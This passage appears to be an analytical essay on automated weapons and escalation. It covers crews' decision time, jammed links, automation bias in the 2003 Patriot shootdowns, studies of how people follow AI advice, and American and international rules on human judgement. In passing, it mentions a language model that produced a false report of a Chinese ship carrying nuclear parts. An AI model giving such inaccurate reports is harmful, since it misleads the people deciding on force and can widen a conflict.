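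Those tank defences attack objects with nobody inside, as do most of the weapons that leave the least time to decide. Michael argued that an automated response to the hypersonic missile in his example would carry little risk, because the interception would happen in space against "something that's trying to get you". If the identification is right, that is a strong reply to the speed objection, because human judgement is then least needed in the decisions that leave the least time for it.

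How long a crew has to decide depends on how its system classifies the object. An aircraft normally allows several minutes, but ARI reports that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile. Speed distinguishes aircraft from missiles only at the extremes. An object flying at 900 m/s cannot be an airliner, but a fighter can reach 300 m/s, and one that appears low at 25 km leaves the same 67 seconds as the slower missile.

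Many other escalatory decisions are slower. If a ship detects a boat 20 km away, approaching at 10 m/s, and must stop it before it comes within 2 km, the crew has about half an hour. A government deciding whether to sink a drone ship or shoot down a patrol plane that keeps circling may have even longer, because it loses little by waiting. President Trump had time to reconsider the strikes he had approved over the lost Global Hawk.

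The time a person has to decide also depends on how early they notice a possible threat. By Turkey's account, the Russian bomber it shot down in 2015 spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace, but Turkish forces had been warning it for five minutes. In the Red Sea, Rear Admiral Marc Miguez noticed that a Houthi scouting drone would often appear 5 or 10 minutes before an attack. A captain who recognises the drone has minutes, instead of the seconds he would have after a missile launch, to find out which airliners are nearby, call headquarters and decide what he will do if a missile follows.

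Michael Santoro, a management professor, draws a different conclusion in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He thinks that human overrides are least reliable when time is shortest, and that operators should watch for signs of general system failure rather than second-guess individual shots. Operators have longer to react to a pattern of errors than to a single missile. This approach could work well against a fault that slowly raises the error rate. It helps much less with escalation, because the first mistaken shot may kill an airliner's passengers before there are enough errors to form a pattern.

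### Buying time

Forces can lengthen their time budgets by detecting missiles farther away. Detecting the faster missile at 50 km instead of 25 km would raise the budget from 16 seconds to 43. The horizon often limits how far a ship's radar can detect a missile. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying 5 metres above the waves, the limit is about 28 km. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, it is about 235 km, which would give a budget of nearly 13 minutes against the slower missile if it were launched from that far away. The actual budget may be shorter because small objects are difficult to detect against the sea.

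A ship can also stay further from the coast, although its mission may not allow that. The strait at the southern end of the Red Sea is about 20 miles (32 km) wide, so a ship escorting tankers through the middle is roughly 16 km from either shore. A 300 m/s missile fired from the shore would leave it 37 seconds, however good its radar was. Sending the tankers around Africa, as many shipping companies did, would give the ship more time.

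The time available also depends on how a force is armed. A ship with a reliable close-in gun can wait longer before firing its missiles, because it can fall back on the gun if it waits too long. Jamming an incoming weapon's radar kills nobody, so a crew can often start with that while it works out what the contact is. If the ship has no crew, its owner may prefer to risk losing it rather than fire early. Commanders also decide how much preparation to complete before a threat appears. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, an old Navy training slide, describes a state of readiness in which firing takes very few human steps and the system may engage automatically if the commander chooses. That posture saves the crew time but gives it fewer chances to notice a mistake.

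An opponent can take back any time the defender has gained for making a decision. Faster missiles leave less time, lower-flying ones are detected later, and larger salvoes divide the officer's attention. Salvoes can also be cheap. The *60 Minutes* report compared 10,000-dollar drones with interceptors costing up to 4 million dollars, so one interceptor can cost as much as 400 drones. TWZ reports in *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* that the Houthis also mixed drones with cruise and ballistic missiles, which forces a crew to sort out several kinds of threat at once. If the opponent also automates its own firing, it can launch the next salvo before people on the other side have understood the first, which makes a flash war easier to start.

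This pressures every navy to automate its defence, even if it would rather not, but it is a weaker reason to automate attacks. An opponent's fast missiles don't shorten the time available to decide whether to sink its sonar drone, unless the drone is helping to aim them.

### When the link fails

Time to decide is useless if the person cannot communicate with the weapon. An officer aboard a ship is near the launcher, but a drone operator depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. If the link is lost, a weapon that needs approval cannot attack, but a supervised weapon carries on with nobody able to stop it unless its designers have programmed it to do otherwise. For example, according to SIPRI, published details suggest that Israel's Trophy protection system, when mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

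Militaries under heavy jamming want weapons that keep going when they lose contact with their operators, because a weapon that shuts down is safe but useless. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming cut off Ukrainian drone pilots so often that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish an attack by themselves if the link fails in the last kilometre. Horowitz has also argued in War on the Rocks that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical for American forces preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

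How much this matters for escalation depends on how old the last human decision is. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers its final kilometre in about half a minute, so little is likely to change in that time if the pilot has already chosen the target. A weapon that searches for its own targets may attack long after the last human decision. Work describes an American design, LOCAAS, that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried about mistaken attacks, particularly on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let operators intervene, but Work notes that it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

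A government that jams every signal near its coast may therefore prevent an officer from calling a weapon away from the government's own patrol plane, without knowing she is there.

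## Whether a person's judgement is independent of the machine's

An officer with a working link and plenty of time is still no check on the system if she believes whatever is on her screen. Suppose an air defence system wrongly labels 50 of 1,000 contacts as hostile, and an officer judging alone gets one contact in ten wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will catch about 45 of the 50. If she tends to make mistakes about the same contacts, because she uses the same radar and trusts its labels, she could miss all 50 and still be right 90 per cent of the time overall. Her overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes she will catch.

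### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait in March 2003 had time to think. As the jet began its descent to base in the middle of the night, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired.

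The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry and puts the time available at about a minute, far longer than the 10 seconds ARI reports. The estimate comes from investigators who had American and British witness statements. They concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system".

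The unanswered query was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew were therefore checking its conclusion against part of its own evidence. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for another type of query that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly with a fuller picture of the airspace.

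The battery's recent success may have made the label more believable. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command account, reports that the operators were newly trained and that the battery had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

Enemy missiles were rare in this war, though, and friendly aircraft were common. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Patriots shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, according to MIT Technology Review. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, with too little on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq.

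On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The order to ready the launchers had allowed the system to fire automatically. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the invasion, a rate that led an Army general to ask for a separate review of human performance, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

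The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also investigated and concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. More involvement alone would not have been enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Hawley, the Army psychologist behind *Patriot Wars*, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Breaking Defense, which quotes him, described the Patriot's use in 2003 as a case of the "illusion of human judgment", in which a person is nominally in the loop but too complacent or inattentive to exercise any.

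In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. He argues that the contractors who wrote the Patriot's code were too cut off from the soldiers who would use it, and that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The British inquiry partly supports him. It found that the criteria for classifying missiles were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, regardless of which ones Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed a known identification problem, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

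Ding gives a good reason to fix software before relying on people to catch its mistakes. But the operator is there to catch those mistakes, so a software fault doesn't explain why the operator missed it. In this case, the software misidentified a jet as a missile, and the crew's training discouraged them from questioning the software.

### How reliance goes wrong

Psychologists distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's bad advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission may carry the greater risk of escalation. An air defence display can mark a missile as hostile, but it has no symbol for a shot that another government will treat as an act of war, so an officer who relies on the display will get no warning of that risk.

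Attention also fades during long watches. In a 1948 study prompted by the problems of RAF radar operators, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Rare targets are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Someone supervising a reliable weapon also has to watch for rare errors over long periods.

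People who watch a machine work can also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall even though an alarm was sounding. All 228 people aboard died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the crash to human error and poor design, including a flood of alerts that made it hard to work out what was wrong. An officer who has to take over from an air defence system during an attack has far less time than those pilots had to understand the situation.

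Skills decay when people stop using them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. Patriot officers' training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

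Newer software creates the same problems in offices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps and repeatedly ask for permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence concerns programmers and other civilians, who can often undo a mistake. The risk of death might keep a naval officer more alert, though the Patriot crews trusted their system despite that risk.

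Rejecting a machine's good advice can be as dangerous as accepting its bad advice. Researchers call this rejection algorithm aversion, and the usual example is the crew of the *Vincennes*, who disregarded a correct radar reading. People can also do harm by taking over when a machine is working well. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the right angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Operators have to know when to defer, so simply telling them to be more sceptical would lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

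### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on advice from a machine. They found little work on how AI affects decisions in international politics, apart from research on crisis escalation such as a 2022 article by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment used a simpler task than managing a crisis. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom had to say whether pictures showed their own country's military aircraft or an enemy's.

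Each participant began with five practice rounds and learned immediately whether each answer was right. In the next ten rounds, the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features, and participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

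Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the task was harder. A thoroughly tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but when the adviser was still in training, participants were more willing to follow the AI than the human.

People with moderate experience of AI relied on it most. Those who knew least about AI and had used it least switched about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

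The curve is weaker evidence about over-reliance than it appears. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the most experienced people may have judged the advice better or may just have been more stubborn. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have little judgement of their own to give up, and a trained operator should have more.

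### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

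Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young people in the public sample switched at nearly the same rate for both.

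The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These figures probably don't measure distrust of AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept her answer after learning that the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

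The difference between the public and the cadets in following bad advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public participants came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The cadets took it three years later, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed bad advice.

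Both experiments may also understate how much people rely on machines in practice. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol as soon as the Tornado appeared on their display. The advice in the experiments was also only an identification, whereas a current language model can add a fluent explanation, which people often mistake for a sign of accuracy. Neither experiment tested whether cadets would resist advice that came with such an explanation.

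### People and machines together

If a person and a machine make different mistakes, a team of the two could do better than either alone. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, teams on average did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

An ideal team would follow the person or the machine, whichever was right, but the teams in these experiments evidently could not tell often enough which one was. For an air defence crew, that suggests leaving the machine to do what it does better, perhaps calculating where a missile will land, and giving the officer a judgement the machine can't make.

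### A thousand proposed attacks

A reviewer can also stop attacks that should go ahead. If a system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer has time to consider all 950 correct ones but rejects 5 per cent of them, she stops about 48 correct attacks.

| Who checks | Wrong attacks stopped | Wrong attacks let through | Correct attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 |
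| A reviewer who catches 80% | 40 | 10 | about 48 |
| A reviewer who catches 30% | 15 | 35 | about 48 |
| A supervisor who would catch 30% but can act in time only half the time | about 8 | about 42 | about 24 |

The first reviewer is independent enough to catch most of the machine's mistakes. The second might be the same officer after a year of approving proposals that were nearly always right. Because of automation bias, she misses 25 of the 40 mistakes that the first reviewer catches. Someone who knows only that a person approved every attack would not notice the difference. The supervisor stops even fewer wrong attacks because she is often too late.

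The second reviewer blocks about three correct attacks for every wrong one she stops, so her review is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong attack is more than about three times as bad as blocking a correct one. For the first reviewer the ratio is about 1.2. The supervisor's lack of time halves both the number of wrong attacks she stops and the number of correct ones she blocks, so her ratio is also about three. If a wrong attack would sink a neutral ship and blocking a correct one would only delay an attack on an ammunition truck by a day, all three are probably worth having. If the system is shooting at missiles aimed at a crowded ship, blocking 48 correct shots could be far worse than firing 50 wrong ones at debris.

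Human review also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the second reviewer stops one or two of them and blocks about 50 correct attacks, or roughly 33 for each wrong one stopped. She may stop even fewer, since rarer errors are harder to spot. A commander could reduce the number of correct attacks she blocks by asking her to review only the attacks that might escalate the conflict. If there were 50 of those, and nearly all were correct, she would wrongly block two or three.

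In these numbers, the reviewer's catch rate and her rate of false vetoes are separate, but in practice they are linked. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong attacks but also block more correct ones. To improve one rate without worsening the other, she needs better information or better judgement.

### Whether training and experience help

Horowitz argues that automation bias may decline as people learn more about AI. He expects early hype, when users overestimate a system and stop looking for mistakes. Later there may be a "trust gap", when they underestimate it. With enough experience, their trust should match the system's performance. Kahn adds that armed forces are unusually well placed to achieve this, because they can test their systems thoroughly and decide how all users train.

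The cadets' results are encouraging for this view, particularly because the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. But experience with AI in general differs from experience with one reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when their system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose system has been right 500 times in a row has learned to trust it. That trust will usually serve her well, but it fails when the system is wrong, and she is there to catch those errors.

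There is some evidence that experience can make matters worse. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience and drilling had also strengthened Patriot crews' trust in their system by 2003 without teaching them when that trust was misplaced. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say operators trusted it partly because of its performance in the 1991 Gulf War, which the Army considered good. They also fault training that relied more on rote drills than on judgement.

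Training is more likely to help if it includes the machine's failures. Instructors could show Patriot crews a mix of real missiles and friendly jets that the system had labelled as missiles, so that crews would fail if they accepted or rejected every label. They could also switch the automation off for part of an exercise so that crews practise the skills the Army found had faded. Target recognition suits this kind of practice because the instructor knows what each contact is and can tell the crew straight away.

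### Vetoes that nobody can mark

It is often impossible to know whether a decision about escalation was right. Suppose an officer stops a system from firing at a patrol plane, and the crisis passes. The plane's government might have gone to war over its loss, or it might only have protested. Nobody will find out, because the attack never happened. For the same reason, nobody can say whether she catches 80 per cent or 30 per cent of the attacks that would have escalated the conflict.

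The feedback she does get is lopsided. If she vetoes a shot and the contact turns out to be an attacker, the ship may be hit and her superiors will investigate. If her veto prevents a war, nothing happens, and she may seem to have worried needlessly. An officer who learns sensibly from this feedback may therefore veto less often, even if her vetoes were right. When she approves an attack that escalates the conflict, the retaliation may come weeks later, after many other provocations, and historians may disagree about which one mattered.

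In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they can learn those patterns through practice and feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but an officer judging how a foreign government will react has few regular patterns to learn and little practice. If one proposed attack in 1,000 carries a serious risk of escalation and she reviews 200 a year, she will see such a case about once every five years.

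Exercises can give an officer more cases and an immediate result. But the people who write an exercise decide whether the imaginary government retaliates, so she learns to predict what they think it would do. If they misunderstand the adversary, everyone who does the exercise will learn the same mistake. If engineers then use those exercises to train the weapon's software, the officer's judgement and the machine's will match, and both may be wrong.

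## What law and military policy require of the human

Neither American policy nor any treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Most of the rules concern how engineers design and test the weapon, how crews train and who is responsible for the result, and hardly any mention escalation. An officer who reacts slowly, or who believes whatever is on her screen, may still meet every legal requirement of her role.

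### The law of war and rules of engagement

The law of war places duties on people rather than on weapons. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A captain can't pass these duties to his software by switching on an automatic mode. But the treaty doesn't limit how long before the shot he may decide to attack, and lawyers disagree about how much of the checking he can do in advance.

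An attack can meet all these requirements and still widen a war. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but that comparison leaves out how another government will react. If two navies are at war, one may lawfully sink the other's sonar drone, even if the drone is guarding missile submarines.

Rules of engagement, a military's orders to its own forces about when they may fire, come closer to dealing with escalation, and governments use them to keep control of a crisis. Under the de-escalation paragraph in the unclassified part of the US standing rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, American forces should warn whoever is threatening them and offer a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. On the warship in the strait, somebody has to send that warning and then judge whether the aircraft is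 responding to it. An automatic mode that fires at a fixed range will do so without waiting for a response. The rule also offers little protection in a decision that lasts 16 seconds, because it applies only when time permits.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, American officials explained that the word is deliberately flexible because the right level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

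The Department of Defense also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgement. Its controls must show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have warned the Patriot director in 2003 that his order would let his launchers fire automatically.

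None of this requires a person in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in the directive. The American paper of 2018 argued for "judgment" over "control" on the grounds that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike controls the weapon but exercises very little judgement. That is a fair criticism of rubber-stamping, but it also follows that a commander can exercise judgement by studying an area, choosing a suitable weapon and launching it, even if he cannot stop it afterwards. This is a weakness for managing escalation, because the situation may change while the weapon is still searching and make his judgement out of date.

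How much scrutiny a weapon receives depends on its category.

| Kind of weapon | What the operator can do | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Choose the target | No |
| Supervised autonomous, defending bases, ships or vehicles against equipment | Stop the attack | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do | Depends on the weapon | No |
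| Any other autonomous weapon | Depends on the weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Three senior officials must agree at each of two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

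Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator selects the target. If the operator picks out four fighters flying together and fires a missile that chooses among them, the missile is semi-autonomous, because she selected that group. If she sends it to attack any fighter of that model, it is autonomous and may need senior review. The difference matters for escalation because a neutral country may fly the same model.

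The exemption for supervised defences covers weapons such as the Phalanx and the Patriot when they shoot down incoming missiles. These weapons must still meet the general standard but don't need the senior review. The argument from speed is strongest for them, but some of the best-known mistakes have also involved them, including the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The exemption applies to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. The Pentagon has long counted ships and aircraft as materiel, so the word doesn't clearly exclude a crewed plane.

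The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. That covers most of the ways a weapon could cause accidental escalation, but not inadvertent escalation, because a captain who shoots down a patrol plane without foreseeing the other side's reaction still intended to attack the plane. The word "escalation" does not appear in the directive. The under secretary for policy could still raise the subject in a review, since strategy is part of the job, but the reviewers' checklist does not require anyone to do so.

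The 2023 revision loosened the rules in at least two places. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft not to choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The newer version omits this and relies on the general requirement to stop or ask for input. It also adds the defence of uncrewed craft to the exemptions. The arms control writer Michael Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to make deployment easier, and these changes partly support his view.

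Outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers interpret "appropriate". A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The January memo and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued three memoranda on AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

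The directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" was still in force in June, when the president ordered the Pentagon to update it, so it goes too far to say the Pentagon dropped that standard in January. The clause governs what suppliers may forbid, while the directive governs how the department builds and uses weapons. The clause does prevent a supplier's contract from demanding more human involvement than the law does.

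Anthropic, an AI company, supplied tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. That would mean a human in the loop, which is stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and an appeals court had upheld the decision by the start of October, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

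Each side has a serious argument. A company that knows its model's error rate may be the first to see that a weapon built on it is unsafe. But a supplier that can restrict a weapon's use also gains a say in military decisions, and voters can't hold it responsible for them. For a weapon's designer, any requirement for human approval has to come, in practice, from the government's own rules.

### A doctrine that foresees human monitoring

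In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed services choose what to attack. It didn't publish the new text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which NDTV republished. A chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

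The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. But officers plan and train from doctrine, and this doctrine treats human supervision as the expected next stage after human approval.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and fires on targets by itself, so the statement can be true only if the official was not counting older software of that kind as AI. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also vague. It could mean a commander's decision to begin a mission, and the claim about a human in the loop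 would then hold even if nobody approved the individual shots.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable but never uses the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon could meet that definition if the supervisor's intervention works.

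Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would reduce that risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one designers can consult. That directive may be replaced before weapons now in development reach their second review. At the end of September Hegseth ordered the department to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, and the Army's guidance for carrying out the order calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

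### What Congress might require

Congress could put the standard into law through the 2027 defence authorisation bill, and committees in the two chambers have approached it differently. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its text on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify some of what that means. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and record how they selected targets.

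The committee's text would be a real change from the directive, which permits supervised weapons as one of several kinds of autonomous weapon. Under the text, a munition that searches for targets with no link to its operator would be hard to justify. But a system can allow supervision and still act too fast for the supervisor, and the published account of the text mentions no minimum time for a response.

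The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported honestly, it could begin to show how many times operators have stopped a weapon from hitting the wrong target, which nobody now knows. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

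The House Armed Services Committee addressed a different gap, which is that the directive does not currently cover decision-support systems. Its version would extend the directive to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

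The House text may matter more for escalation. The false report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear parts came from a language model that did not carry out any attack, so a stricter rule on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. The scope of the House text is hard to limit, however, because almost all military software influences decisions about force in some way. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but told the magazine that the challenge would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

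By October the two chambers had not agreed on a final bill, which usually happens only in December. Neither committee's text, as reported, would require a person to approve each conventional attack.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets needs "context-appropriate human involvement". This may be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. Like the American standard, the British one leaves the amount of involvement to whoever judges the context, but it is more explicit that a person's involvement may end before the weapon attacks.

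China appears stricter, but the ban it favoured at the UN talks in 2018 would restrict China very little. The ban was on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which China defined by a list of features that includes having no human involvement throughout the whole process and being impossible to terminate once started. Few militaries would want a weapon that nobody could switch off. A later Chinese paper used a similar list to define "unacceptable" weapons and left other autonomous weapons open to regulation. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. That warning is closer to the subject of escalation than anything in the American directive, but the paper sets no rule for the officer at the console.

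Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons but says each state should decide how. It considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and opposes a new treaty. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons.

The four governments' standards sound different, but all four would let the captain in the strait keep running his warship as he is, with its air defences in automatic mode and an officer watching.

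### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2024, drafts from its expert group have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for "judgment" with the "control" that campaigners and many other states want. The two words address different failures. An officer who approves attacks by reflex has control but does not use judgement. A commander may choose a missile carefully and still lose control of it once it cannot be recalled.

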